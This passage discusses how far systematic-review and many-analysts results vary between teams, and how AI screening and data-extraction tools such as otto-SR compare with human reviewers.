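The 10% rule is strict when the effect is small. In the walking example, using the six-month reading changes the result by 13%, from 3.0 to 2.6 mmHg, so the review would fail the test even though its conclusion stayed the same. For risk ratios and similar measures, the researchers compared logarithms, which are zero when a treatment has no effect. A risk ratio of 0.50 would pass if the second team got anything from 0.47 to 0.53, but a risk ratio of 0.95 would fail if the second team got 0.94 or 0.96, even though no patient would notice the difference.

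The results below include 95% confidence intervals for the percentages where the researchers gave them.

| | Blind | After correction | After correction, with two different data choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not fully replicable | 8 of 10 (49% to 96%) | 5 of 10 (24% to 76%) | 6 of 10 |
| Meaningfully different | 1 of 10 (1% to 40%) | 0 of 10 (0% to 28%) | 2 of 10 |

The only meaningful difference in the blind phase was a change in significance. It occurred because the coordinator had not told the replicators about a limit on the length of follow-up, so they misjudged one study's eligibility. After correction, the remaining variation came mainly from unclear eligibility criteria, missing rules for selecting results and the original reviewers' extraction errors.

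Neither phase shows exactly what another competent team would have found. The blind results include mistakes that the coordinator caused. The corrected results probably understate how much competent teams could reasonably disagree, because the replicators changed 10 of their 13 disputed eligibility decisions after seeing what the original team had done. Where the published criteria were ambiguous, the replicators may have adopted the original team's interpretation, which an independent team would have had no reason to do.

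The last column of the table comes from two analyses that the researchers added after seeing the data. In a meta-analysis of survival times, they had used an algorithm to reconstruct some results from published graphs. The algorithm's developers warn that it can be inaccurate when an article omits certain counts. When the researchers removed the doubtful results, the pooled estimate was no longer significant. In the other meta-analysis, they added a study that reported medians and ranges, from which they had to estimate the mean and standard deviation, and the pooled estimate changed direction. Competent reviewers could defend either choice in both cases, so the finding of no meaningful differences depended partly on how the researchers handled incompletely reported data.

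Ten reviews are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. If a quarter of all repeated reviews gave a meaningfully different result, a sample of ten would contain no such review about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰). The ten were also unusual because they were the only ones among 300 that reported their searches and data fully enough to be repeated and had no more than ten studies in the meta-analysis. Most reviews report less of the information a second team would need to repeat them.

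Hamilton and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of a meaningful difference is crude, since it ignores clinically important changes in effect size. They doubt a better definition would have altered their findings, because most of the changes were small. However, nobody repeated the certainty ratings, so the study could not show whether a recommendation would have changed if a second team had graded the evidence differently.

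These results are a useful baseline for testing an AI by having it repeat a published review. Two experienced people working from the written methods got estimates more than 10% away from the original in eight of ten reviews, so a difference that large does not by itself show that the AI did badly. A change in the direction or significance of the result is less common and deserves an explanation.

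### Comparisons in which more conclusions changed

In *Errors in the conduct of systematic reviews of pharmacological interventions* (2010), Ford, Guyatt and colleagues found more serious changes when they repeated eight reviews of drugs for irritable bowel syndrome. They reapplied each review's eligibility criteria, extracted the data from all eligible trials and recalculated 16 pooled effects. In five reviews, between 13% and 29% of the included trials did not meet the reviewers' own criteria. Six reviews had missed eligible trials, and all eight contained data extraction errors.

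Five of the 16 pooled effects moved by 10% or more. A further four moved less but still changed statistical significance, which can happen when a result starts close to the significance threshold. Ford and colleagues mainly measured the effect of correcting mistakes, and all the reviews concerned one condition, so their rates may not apply elsewhere. They also did not work blind, whereas the REPRISE replicators did at first.

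Two teams can also disagree when neither has made an obvious mistake. One natural experiment involved rhBMP-2, a bone-growth protein that surgeons use in spinal fusion, an operation that joins vertebrae. The usual alternative is a graft of the patient's own bone. After a controversy about the protein's harms, its manufacturer, Medtronic, gave its trial data to a Yale University project, which commissioned independent reviews from teams at the University of York and Oregon Health & Science University. *Comparison of two independent systematic reviews of trials* (Low, Ross and colleagues, 2017) compares the two reviews.

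Both teams received the same objectives, funding and time, and the same records of 2,091 patients from 17 trials. They had no contact with each other. Both decided to pool only randomized trials of spinal fusion, and they had 11 of these in common. York also obtained patient records from one trial that Medtronic had not sponsored.

York and Oregon differed mainly in how they grouped the operations. York pooled all types of surgery after finding no evidence that the effect differed between them. Oregon analysed operations through the front of the spine separately from those through the back, because surgeons regard them as different procedures with different risks. Low and colleagues consider both approaches defensible.

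| Outcome | York | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Successful fusion at 24 months, risk ratio | 1.14 (1.03 to 1.25) | Front 1.05 (0.88 to 1.24); back 1.16 (0.96 to 1.41) |
| Change in disability score, 0 to 100, lower is better | −3.5 (−6.5 to −0.5) | Front −7.4 (−14.0 to −0.7); back −2.0 (−4.9 to 0.9) |
| Cancer at 24 months, risk ratio | Not reported | 3.45 (1.98 to 6.00) |
| Cancer up to 48 months, risk ratio | 1.98 (0.86 to 4.54) | 1.82 (0.84 to 3.95) |

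York's fusion estimate lies between Oregon's two estimates, but only York's is statistically significant. Splitting the patients into smaller groups widens the intervals, which explains part of the difference in significance. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because a simple fixed-effect average of Oregon's two estimates is still not significant, with a risk ratio of about 1.10 and an interval from 0.97 to 1.25. York's additional trial and the teams' different statistical models may account for the rest.

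York concluded that rhBMP-2 makes fusion more likely but reduces pain by too little to matter to patients, and that the evidence on cancer was inconclusive. It advised doctors to explain these findings so that patients could choose. Oregon concluded that the protein had "no proven clinical advantage over bone graft" and might cause important harms, which made it difficult to say who should receive it. It did so even though its own analysis of operations done from the front of the body showed a significant improvement in disability. The researchers who compared the two reviews disagreed about how much the differences mattered.

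Published reviews on the same topic differ even more in what they include. *Systematic Differences between Cochrane and Non-Cochrane Meta-Analyses on the Same Topic* (Useem, Brennan and colleagues, 2015) paired 40 Cochrane meta-analyses in heart and circulatory medicine with 40 from other teams in the same field. Each pair was matched on condition, treatment and outcome, and its two reviews appeared within five years of each other.

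In the 34 pairs that gave enough detail to compare, 215 of the 344 trials (62.5%) appeared in only one of the two reviews. In 15 of the 32 pairs that did not fully overlap, the later review's access to newer trials could not explain the differences. For example, two reviews of omega-3 fatty acids and death both came out in 2004. Cochrane pooled 44 trials and found no significant effect, while the other team pooled six of the same trials and found a significant effect.

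Of the 40 pairs, 15 disagreed. In seven, only one result was significant, and in three, one effect was at least twice as large as the other. In the remaining five, the effects went in opposite directions, or one review showed an effect and the other practically none. These five are less alarming than they sound, because neither review in any of them had a significant result.

The other 25 pairs agreed by these standards, although many shared few trials. Two 2011 reviews of statins and death, for example, shared only 5 of 26 trials but did not count as discrepant. In six of the seven pairs that differed in significance, the non-Cochrane review reported the significant result. Non-Cochrane reviews also generally reported larger effects. Useem and colleagues could not tell which set of reviews was closer to the truth.

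### Why most conclusions survive and some don't

A single disagreement is often too small to change a conclusion. In the walking review, using the six-month reading lowered one trial's result by 4 mmHg but the pooled estimate by only 0.4, because the ten trials have equal weight. The pooled reduction stays significant as long as it is at least 2.4 mmHg, so one trial's result would have to fall by more than 6 mmHg to make it nonsignificant. Several disagreements can add up to a large shift, but they partly cancel if they point in different directions.

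This protection is weaker when a review has **few studies**. If the walking review had only three trials, the same change of 4 mmHg in one would move the pooled estimate by 1.3 mmHg. The confidence interval would also be wider, but the shift would still grow from 0.3 to 0.6 standard errors. Including or excluding a whole trial can have a larger effect. In the REPRISE sample, the original review of sleep deprivation pooled six studies and the blinded replicators pooled three.

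Meta-analyses are also usually small. In the reviews that Nguyen and colleagues collected, the first meta-analysis in each review had a median of six studies, and at least a quarter had four or fewer. Before expecting disagreements to average out, a reviewer should check how many studies there are and whether one or two carry most of the weight.

Conclusions also change easily when a result lies near a threshold. An estimate with a P value of 0.04 loses significance if it moves towards zero by a tenth of a standard error, while one with a P value of 0.0001 would have to move by almost two standard errors. The same calculation works for any threshold a guideline panel sets, such as a minimum benefit of 2 mmHg. Reviewers can do it without a second team, as soon as they have a pooled estimate.

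Two teams may answer different versions of **a loosely worded question**. The objectives for the rhBMP-2 reviews did not specify whether to combine different operations. Among the matched reviews of heart and circulatory treatments, one pair consisted of a review of the herb Acanthopanax and a review of traditional Chinese patent medicine, and their effect estimates differed by at least a factor of two. That gap may have little to do with either team's judgment. Published methods often leave such questions open. Hamilton and colleagues cite an evaluation of 41 reviews in which fewer than a third gave enough information for someone else to decide which studies belonged in each analysis.

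The next table orders the comparisons by how much the second analysis took over from the original.

| Comparison | What the two analyses had in common | Results that changed direction or significance |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Studies, extracted numbers and statistical method | 0 of 111 |
| Hamilton and colleagues, blind | Articles to choose from, written criteria and statistical method | 1 of 10 |
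| Ford and colleagues | Question and written criteria | 4 of 16 changed significance |
| Useem and colleagues | Topic, treatment and outcome | 12 of 40 |

Results change more often when the second team has more to decide. The samples are small and cover different fields, and some changes came from mistakes or newer trials, so the table can't show how much of the increase is due to judgment. It suggests, though, that a low rate of change in a tightly controlled repeat is a poor guide to what happens when a second team starts with only the question. Likewise, a low rate for an AI given a finished list of studies is a poor guide to the results when an AI has to find and select the studies itself.

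### The missing exercise with 15 teams

Page and colleagues originally planned a larger study, in which 30 reviews would each be repeated by one team, and 15 teams would each repeat the same two reviews. For those two, every team would receive all the included articles and an outcome to study, but would not learn which results the original reviewers had used. The teams would choose the data and the method themselves, and could decide not to pool the studies. The researchers wanted reviews whose trials offered several usable results and differed in their risk of bias. They also planned to interview the teams about their decisions.

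The 15-team exercise seems never to have taken place. Hamilton and colleagues describe their study of ten reviews as the last in the REPRISE project, and it is also listed as the fourth and final study in the University of Oxford's archive entry for the plan by Page and colleagues. In that study, a single pair of replicators repeated each meta-analysis once. One repeat can show that two teams reached different results, but not how widely the results of 15 competent teams would have varied or whether the published result would have been near the middle or at the edge of their range.

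## What many-analysts projects show and how far it applies to reviews

Researchers have run many-analysts projects on single datasets, but no group has run a similar exercise in which 15 teams repeat the same review. In a many-analysts project, organisers give independent teams the same data and question. Each team decides which observations to use, how to define its variables and which statistical model to fit, and reports its result before seeing anyone else's. Any differences between the results therefore come only from the teams' choices or mistakes. Organisers usually promise every team co-authorship whatever it finds, so nobody gains by hunting for a significant result.

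### Projects built around a single question

In an early project, *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. Every team received the same records of 2,053 players and the 3,147 referees they had played under. The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89, slightly lower odds of a red card for players with dark skin, to 2.93, almost three times the odds, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a significant bias against players with dark skin, and nine found no significant relationship. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Neither their expertise nor their prior beliefs readily explained the differences in their results.

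One objection is that the teams were not all answering the same question. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021) reanalysed the project in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?* and argue that the results diverged mainly because the research question was unclear. According to *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease* (Kowall, Ahrenfeldt and colleagues, 2025), Auspurg and Brüderl identified four interpretations of the question. A team that compares all players, for instance, answers a different question from one that compares only players in the same position. The York and Oregon reviews of bone-growth protein diverged for the same reason. Anyone who reads only the headline question still faces this spread of results, but a more precise question would remove much of it.

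Later projects found wide variation in other fields. In a brain-imaging project by Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020), 70 teams tested nine hypotheses on scans from 108 people. *Same data, different analysts* (Gould, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) reports that 84% of those teams found significant support for one hypothesis and 21% for another. On average, a fifth of the teams got a result that differed substantially from the majority's.

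Gould and colleagues recruited 174 teams to answer one of two questions in ecology. Some teams estimated how competition with siblings affects the growth of young blue tits. Their 141 usable estimates ranged from a large reduction in growth to almost none, and some were significant in the opposite direction, but the average was clearly a reduction. Other teams estimated how grass cover affects the number of eucalyptus seedlings. Their 85 usable estimates averaged close to zero, yet about a third were significant in one direction or the other. A reader who saw only one team's paper would probably have reached the right conclusion about blue tits, but could have concluded either that grass cover increases the number of eucalyptus seedlings or that it reduces it.

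Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, asked 73 teams to test the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. The teams produced 1,253 statistical models with usable results. About a quarter of the estimates were significantly negative, 17% were significantly positive, and the rest were not significant. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, so there were 89 conclusions in all. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23, and decided in 12 that the data could not test it.

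The organisers catalogued the teams' decisions and tried to work out which ones affected the estimates. The 107 decisions that at least three teams had made explained only 2.6% of the variation in the estimates, and the researchers' characteristics explained at most another 1.2%. The share of a team's tests that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in conclusions, so teams also interpreted similar numbers differently, as the eight reviewers of the magnesium trials did.

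The variation in results that Breznau and colleagues describe as massive looks much smaller in effect sizes. *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes* (Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele, 2023) points out that 90% of the estimates were within 0.037 standard deviations of zero. The dataset contained tens of thousands of observations, so even a tiny effect could be significant. Most teams agreed that immigration made very little difference, but a count of significant results does not show this.

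Some of the variation in these projects comes from mistakes. Breznau and colleagues re-ran every team's code, and some teams changed their results or conclusions after learning of a coding error or a mismatch between the model they planned and the one they ran. Organisers who don't check the code will count such errors as differences of judgment.

### The non-standard error

Comparing the spread between teams with the uncertainty that researchers already report helps show whether the spread is large. Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Nonstandard Errors*, using 164 teams and 17 years of trading records for a European share-index future. The teams tested six hypotheses about how the market had changed and gave each answer as an average percentage change per year.

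Menkveld and colleagues define the **non-standard error** as the interquartile range of the teams' estimates, which is the width of the middle half. It reflects variation between teams that analyse the same sample, rather than variation between samples, as the standard error does. If every team chose the same analysis and made no mistakes, the non-standard error would be zero, however small the sample.

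For the hypothesis about market efficiency, the median estimate was a fall of 1.1% a year and the non-standard error was 6.7 percentage points. The median team reported a standard error of 2.5 points. To put the two errors on the same scale, Menkveld and colleagues multiply the standard error by 1.35, which gives 3.4 points, the interquartile range that sampling alone would produce if estimates followed a bell curve. The teams' choices therefore spread the estimates about twice as widely as sampling would have.

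The interquartile range excludes extreme results, which matters here because one team estimated a rise of 74,491% a year. A standard deviation would have depended almost entirely on that team's estimate.

"Market efficiency" is also abstract. Some teams measured it by comparing price movements over seconds with those over minutes, and others compared days with months. The first approach tended to show a decline in efficiency, while the second sometimes showed an increase. Estimates varied less for concrete quantities, such as clients' share of trading volume. This supports the objection about vague questions, although the teams still disagreed somewhat on every hypothesis.

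Menkveld and colleagues also tested whether feedback would bring the teams' estimates closer together. Each team received comments from two anonymous evaluators, then read the five best-rated papers, and finally could submit any estimate it now believed, even one it could not have coded itself. The non-standard error fell by 47% over these stages. The same fall for market efficiency would leave it at about 3.5 points, roughly equal to the sampling error. Teams probably corrected some mistakes but also copied the top-rated papers, so the fall doesn't show how much of the original spread was error.

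The teams mostly underestimated how much their results would differ, so a review team that guesses how far another team's answer might be from its own will probably guess too low.

Other projects had larger ratios. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) covers five hypotheses from three many-analysts projects, including the red-card project. The standard deviation of the analysts' estimates was between 1.5 and 4.0 times their average standard error, with a median of 3.1. All five hypotheses were tested on observational data, which usually leave analysts more choices than an experiment does.

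### A random sample of 100 published claims

Organisers of many-analysts projects may pick questions they expect people to disagree about. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) reports a project that largely avoids this problem by using a stratified random sample of 100 studies. The studies were published between 2009 and 2018, in fields from economics and psychology to criminology and education. The organisers took one claim from each study and had at least five people independently reanalyse the original data. In total, 457 people carried out 504 reanalyses.

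Each reanalyst had two tasks. The first was to test the claim with whatever analyses they thought best and reach a single conclusion. The second was to produce one estimate that the organisers could compare with a particular number in the original paper. For the second task, the organisers sometimes specified the data or measure, but never the statistical model.

| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Estimate within 0.05 of the original | 34% of 396 estimates |
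| Estimate within 0.20 of the original | 57% of 396 estimates |
| All estimates for a study within 0.05 of the original | 5 of 95 studies |
| Same conclusion as the original | 74% of 504 reanalyses |
| No effect, or inconclusive | 24% of 504 reanalyses |
| Opposite conclusion | 2% of 504 reanalyses |
| All reanalysts agreed with the original claim | 34 of 100 claims |
| More than half of them agreed | 80 of 100 claims |

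The estimates are in units of Cohen's d, a standardized mean difference. In the invented walking trials, where the standard deviation is 15 mmHg, 0.05 is about 0.75 mmHg and 0.20 is 3 mmHg. The narrower limit is strict, since few patients would notice a change of 0.75 mmHg. The wider limit is too generous when the effect is small, because 3 mmHg is the walking review's entire pooled reduction. The organisers could convert only 396 of the estimates to this scale, so the percentages for estimates and for conclusions are based on different sets of reanalyses.

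Disagreement was concentrated in some of the claims. If each reanalysis had independently had a 74% chance of matching the original conclusion, all five reanalysts would have matched it for about 22% of claims (0.74⁵), but they did so for 34%. Some claims seem to hold up under almost any reasonable analysis while others depend heavily on who analyzes the data, so the average rate of agreement is a poor guide to any particular claim.

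Reanalyses agreed with the original conclusions more often for experiments than for observational studies. All the reanalysts agreed with the original for nearly half of the experimental claims, but for fewer than a third of the observational ones. Individual reanalyses were also 13 percentage points more likely to reach the original conclusion when the study was an experiment. An experimenter decides in advance who receives which treatment, so the analyst has fewer decisions to make about control variables. Even so, estimates varied widely for the blue tit data, which came from an experiment in which researchers moved chicks between nests.

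Reanalysts who rated their own statistical skill highly were about as likely to depart from the original result as those who rated it lower. But most rated themselves near the top of the scale, so the project can't show how beginners would have done. Evaluators also rated how acceptable a subset of the analyses was, and conclusions were no more consistent among the highest-rated ones.

Other projects give mixed evidence on whether better analyses produce more similar results. In the finance project, papers with better ratings or more reproducible code had less extreme results, but the teams' seniority and experience made little difference to the non-standard error. Kowall and colleagues cite a reanalysis of the red-card project in which the analyses that peers trusted more gave more similar results. Gould and colleagues found no strong link between reviewers' ratings of an analysis and how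 far its result was from the average. The quality of the work may still matter more than the analyst's credentials.

The reanalyses also tended to find smaller effects, with a median of 0.35 compared with 0.43 in the original papers. The original researchers may have favoured analyses that produced larger effects, the reanalysts may have favoured smaller ones, or both. Selection probably contributed too, because the organisers chose only claims that rested on a statistically significant result. For the same reason, the project can't show how often a second analyst would find an effect where the first had found none.

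Several features of the design could have made the agreement look better or worse than it should:

- **Anchoring.** Reanalysts received the original paper, because the organisers thought they could not understand the claim properly without it. Seeing the published method and result may have drawn them towards both. Some may instead have wanted to find something new.
- **Self-selection.** Of 1,141 people who signed up, 459 submitted work on time, and they chose which studies to analyse. It is hard to say whether the people who stayed were more careful than average or simply had more time.
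- **Missing studies.** The organisers left out studies whose data they could not obtain, and those where an attempt to reproduce the original number by the original method had failed. Agreement would probably have been lower with these studies included.
- **Mistakes.** Evaluators read descriptions of the analyses and results but did not check whether the code matched them. Some of the disagreement may therefore be error, on either side.

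The project also has only about five reanalysts per claim, too few to show the full range of defensible results for any one study. Its strength is that it covers many ordinary studies, and its results suggest that the earlier projects' findings were not just due to an unlucky choice of question.

### Pooling results that come from one dataset

If organisers combine dozens of analysts' estimates in an ordinary meta-analysis, the result will be falsely precise. Suppose ten analysts analyse the same walking trial of 62 people, and each reports a standard error of 3.8 mmHg. A fixed-effect meta-analysis would treat their results as ten separate trials and give a pooled standard error of 1.2 mmHg, as if 620 people had taken part. With enough analysts, the confidence interval would shrink almost to nothing, even though nobody had collected new data.

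Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis for Many-Analysts and Multiverse Studies*, propose a method that counts the data only once. It has two steps:

1. Estimate the standard deviation between analysts, written τ (tau), with an ordinary random-effects model.
2. Keep that τ fixed, multiply each squared standard error by the number of analysts, K, and pool the estimates again.

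If all the analysts report the same standard error, se, the result is:

standard error of the pooled estimate = √(se² + τ²/K)

In the walking example, a τ of 2 mmHg gives a standard error of √(3.8² + 2²/10), or about 3.85 mmHg. Adding more analysts reduces the second term, because they give a more precise estimate of what the average analysis would find. The standard error never falls below 3.8 mmHg, the uncertainty from having only 62 participants.

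For the red-card data, the method gives a pooled odds ratio of 1.24, with an interval of 1.11 to 1.39. An ordinary meta-analysis gives 1.27, with a much narrower interval of 1.20 to 1.35. The difference can be larger when one team runs many versions of an analysis. Bartoš and colleagues applied both methods to 1,667 versions of an analysis of teenagers' technology use and well-being. The ordinary method gave an effect of −0.010, with an interval of −0.011 to −0.009, which looks like firm evidence of a tiny harm. The single-dataset method gave an interval of −0.03 to 0.01, which includes zero.

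These intervals describe the average analysis. Estimating where another competent analyst's result might fall requires τ, which was 0.13 on the logarithmic scale for the red-card project. If the analysts' underlying answers follow a bell curve, about 95% of them would lie between odds ratios of 0.96 and 1.60. This range is much narrower than the full range of estimates, 0.89 to 2.93, partly because some of the extreme estimates were very imprecise.

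However, τ is probably too low when all the analysts use the same data. The random-effects model in the first step treats their estimates as if they came from separate samples. It subtracts the variation that chance would then produce and counts only the rest as differences between analysts. Analysts who share a dataset also share most of its chance variation, so the model subtracts too much. Holzmeister and colleagues therefore treat estimates of this kind as lower bounds.

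An example from Bartoš and colleagues shows that τ can be estimated as zero even when analysts' choices change the results. Kowall and colleagues had 16 teams study whether unmarried people have more cardiovascular disease, then re-ran one type of analysis with the different sets of control variables the teams had chosen. The relative risks ranged from 1.10 to 1.16, but the estimate of τ was zero. Those differences are small but real, since only the control variables had changed. A project that measures drift should therefore report the plain range or standard deviation of the results alongside τ.

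The method also requires every analyst to answer the same question. If four groups of teams interpret a question in four ways, the average of their estimates may not answer any of the four versions. Bartoš and colleagues suggest looking for separate clusters of estimates as a warning sign. They also assume that the analyses are a fair sample of the plausible ones, and note that several red-card teams ignored that the same players and referees appeared in the data many times.

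### From one dataset to a review

People who review trials usually have fewer analytical choices than people who analyse raw data. They start from published results, and a good protocol has already fixed the outcome, time point and statistical method. Once they have extracted the numbers, the calculation leaves little room for disagreement, as Nguyen's recalculated meta-analyses showed. Many-analysts projects therefore probably overstate how much competent reviewers would differ when analysing the data in a well-specified review. They don't measure disagreement about searching, screening or ratings of bias, because every team starts with the data already collected.

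A study from Gould's field is consistent with this. In *Reliability of meta-analyses in ecology and evolution*, researchers re-extracted data from published meta-analyses on sexual signals and added relevant data that the original reviewers had missed. The differences were mostly small and rarely changed the interpretation. The comparison is loose, though, because these researchers checked and corrected existing reviews, whereas each of Gould's teams designed an analysis from the beginning.

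Analysts' choices also affect a review through its primary studies. Each trial report contains the result of one analysis, and another competent statistician might have reported a different number from the same patients. Pooling averages out some of this variation. Suppose such choices typically shift each walking trial's result by 1.9 mmHg, half of its standard error, and the shifts are unrelated. Across ten equal trials, they contribute 1.9/√10, or 0.6 mmHg, to the uncertainty of the pooled estimate. This raises its standard error from 1.2 to about 1.3 mmHg (√(1.2² + 0.6²)). The interval around the reduction of 3.0 mmHg widens only slightly, from 0.6–5.4 to about 0.4–5.6.

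A random-effects analysis may already include this variation, in which case a separate allowance would count the same uncertainty twice. The walking review's fixed-effect analysis does not include it.

Averaging doesn't help when the choices all push in the same direction. If trial statisticians tend to choose analyses that favour the treatment, ten trials will share the bias and the pooled estimate will keep it. The medians from Aczel and colleagues drop from 0.43 to 0.35, or about 19%. The same drop would take the walking review's reduction from 3.0 to about 2.4 mmHg, roughly the smallest value that is still significant. This is only an illustration, since the studies behind those medians were not clinical trials. Trials with a statistical plan published in advance should be less vulnerable, so reviewers have a practical reason to compare each report with its plan.

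A reviewer's own rules can also affect every trial at once. If the team uses six-month instead of twelve-week readings wherever both exist, and the benefit fades over time, all the affected results will show a smaller benefit. Including more trials won't cancel this out. Pooling therefore protects a review better against the varied choices of trial analysts than against a rule that the reviewers, or an AI working for them, apply throughout.

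### Which figures a reviewer can use

In Aczel's project, 26% of reanalyses did not reach the original conclusion. This is the most useful figure for a review. It can serve as a rough upper bound on how often another competent analyst would fail to confirm a significant finding, if the question is clear and both analysts start with the same studies. The true rate for a review of trials is probably lower, because the 26% includes reanalyses of observational studies and some mistakes. Tendal's study, in which 14% of pooled results led to a different conclusion, is consistent with this bound. The bound doesn't apply to a whole review, because different searches and eligibility decisions can also change the conclusion.

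Multiplying a review's standard error by a ratio from these projects is much harder to justify. Holzmeister and colleagues suggest that a cautious reading of their evidence would roughly double standard errors, but they decline to recommend a fixed multiplier. The ratio also depends on the size of the dataset, because a larger sample reduces the standard error but doesn't make analysts agree. Aczel and colleagues found that large studies were no more robust than small ones. Doubling the walking review's standard error would give an interval from a reduction of 7.7 mmHg to an increase of 1.7. This stress test shows that the finding has little margin for added uncertainty, but it doesn't estimate how much reviewers would disagree.

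The full range of results from a project, such as 0.89 to 2.93, is unsuitable as a bound because it tends to grow as more teams take part, and a single faulty analysis can set either end. The share of estimates within 0.05 of the original, 34%, is not a success rate for reviewers or for an AI, because a result can differ from the original by more than that without any practical consequence.

Only 2% of the reanalyses in Aczel's project reached the opposite conclusion to the original paper. If an AI-run review finds a clear harm where the original review found a clear benefit in the same trials, someone should check for a mistake, such as swapped treatment groups, before treating the reversal as a difference of judgment. A change of sign means much less when the effect is close to zero, as the immigration project showed.

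## How closely AI systems match expert judgments in reviews

An AI system's agreement with an expert means little unless we know how often experts agree with each other. Suppose two experts on the walking review typically agree on 80% of yes-or-no judgment calls, and an AI matches Dr Osei, the review's leader, on 95% of them. The AI matches Dr Osei more often than another expert would, so it may have picked up Dr Osei's habits rather than what competent experts in general would decide.

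### What a match with one expert shows

An AI that could predict exactly how experts split on each judgment would match a randomly chosen expert most often by giving the majority answer. If two randomly chosen experts agree on 80% of judgments, this AI would match a randomly chosen expert on at most 89%. It would reach that limit if experts split about 89 to 11 on every judgment, which gives 80% agreement between two experts (0.887² + 0.113² ≈ 0.80).

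A match of 95% therefore needs another explanation. Either Dr Osei sides with the majority unusually often, or the AI has information about Dr Osei's own answers. That information may have leaked in when developers adjusted the prompts until the answers matched, or through training text that included the published review. Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025), in *LLM4SCREENLIT*, recommend designing tests to guard against the second kind of leak.

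Scoring the same answers against a second expert helps to tell these explanations apart. If the AI has copied Dr Osei, it will match the second expert on about 77% of judgments (0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20). If Dr Osei is a very typical expert, the match could be as high as 89%.

Copying an expert can still be useful. In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), Lewis Goldberg fitted a simple statistical model to each of 29 clinicians who had used personality tests to judge whether psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic. Most of the models were slightly more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Karelaia and Hogarth combined five decades of similar research in *Determinants of Linear Judgment* (2008) and also found that models of judges generally did better than the judges.

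The models did better because they were consistent. A clinician may weigh the same test result differently from one day to the next, while a model always gives it the same weight. This removes independent errors but keeps any habit that affects every case. If Dr Osei tends to rate small trials as less trustworthy, an AI copy will do so every time.

### How researchers make a reference standard

Most tests score an AI against the decisions in a published review. Those decisions are easy to collect, but they include the original team's mistakes. Some researchers therefore use adjudicated answers, for which someone checks the paper being reviewed and decides which answer is right without knowing where each one came from.

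Adjudication can change a score a lot. Suppose an AI matches the original reviewers on 80 of 100 extracted items. On the other 20, the adjudicator sides with the AI ten times, with the reviewers eight times and with neither twice. The AI's accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, and the reviewers, whose answers were correct by definition before adjudication, now score 88%.

If the adjudicator found real mistakes, the new scores are more accurate than the old ones. But if most of the disputed items were defensible either way, a different adjudicator could have put the reviewers ahead of the AI. Adjudicators who look only at disputed items also miss any mistakes that the AI and the reviewers share.

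The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of standard. Madeyski and colleagues reanalysed a test in which one model sorted 4,496 records with 96.2% accuracy but found none of the 172 relevant papers. Another model, with 91.8% accuracy, found 82 of them. They propose a score that weights a missed relevant paper ten times as heavily as an irrelevant one kept. In a set of 9,695 software engineering articles, choosing the most accurate model would have missed 63.3% of the relevant ones, while choosing by the weighted score would have missed 5.8%. Only 7 of the 29 papers they examined reported the full counts readers need to calculate the score.

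### otto-SR

The most favourable results come from otto-SR, a large language model workflow built by a team led by Christian Cao at the University of Toronto. According to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, it used two OpenAI models from 2025, GPT-4.1 for screening and o3-mini for data extraction. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports four phases of tests, the first three of which measured single steps.

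| Phase | Sample | otto-SR | People | Reference standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Screening | 32,357 citations from 5 reviews | Sensitivity 96.7%, specificity 97.9% | Sensitivity 81.7%, specificity 98.1% | Original reviewers' decisions after reading full texts |
| 2. Data extraction | 4,495 data points from 495 studies in 7 reviews | Accuracy 93.1% | Accuracy 79.7% | Adjudicated answers |
| 3. Risk of bias | 345 studies from 12 reviews | Agreement 0.98, 0.95 and 0.74 on three tools | No comparison | Adjudicated answers |

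The people in the first two phases were graduate-level researchers, not the experts who wrote the reviews. In a conference abstract from May 2026, Cao describes the comparison as one with "traditional dual human workflows" and the AI's performance as superhuman. For screening, the superhuman claim depends on a low human baseline. The researchers missed 18.3% of eligible studies, whereas pairs of crowdsourced volunteers in the trial by Gartlehner and colleagues missed only 3%. The volunteers did so partly by keeping far more irrelevant records, but a review team that wanted to miss fewer studies could have told its screeners to keep anything doubtful.

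otto-SR did not face that trade-off to the same degree. If nearly all the citations were ineligible, it wrongly kept only about 65 more of them than the graduates did while missing far fewer eligible studies. The extraction result is also strong, since an accuracy of 93.1% means about 310 wrong data points in 4,495, compared with about 910 at the graduates' rate.

The risk-of-bias figures use Gwet's AC2, which has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently, so the figures aren't comparable with kappas. For a yes-or-no question, AC2 estimates chance agreement as 2 × π × (1 − π), where π is the two raters' average share of "yes" answers.

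For the 60 dogs whose two examiners nearly always said "yes", π is 0.925 and chance agreement is 14%, instead of the 86% used in kappa. AC2 is therefore 0.86, while kappa is 0.18. This is why researchers often prefer AC2 when one answer is much more common than the others. But a high AC2 can hide poor agreement on the rare answer, which is often the one that matters.

On a scale with more than two levels, AC2 also gives partial credit when two ratings are close. Under one common weighting, ratings one level apart on a three-level scale earn 75% of full credit. Suppose 80% of ratings are "low risk", 15% "some concerns" and 5% "high risk". Two raters who differ by one level on 5 trials in 100 then get an AC2 of 0.98, and they still get 0.92 if they differ on 20. But a one-level difference can matter, as in the walking review, where treating "some concerns" as a serious limitation changed the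 recommendation.

otto-SR's 0.98 is for RoB 2, the tool that Cochrane recommends for randomized trials. The 0.95 is for the Newcastle-Ottawa scale, which covers observational studies, and the 0.74 is for QUADAS-2, which covers studies of diagnostic tests. The result for RoB 2 is impressive even with partial credit, but it shows agreement with one set of adjudicators and does not reveal how often a second set would have agreed with the first.

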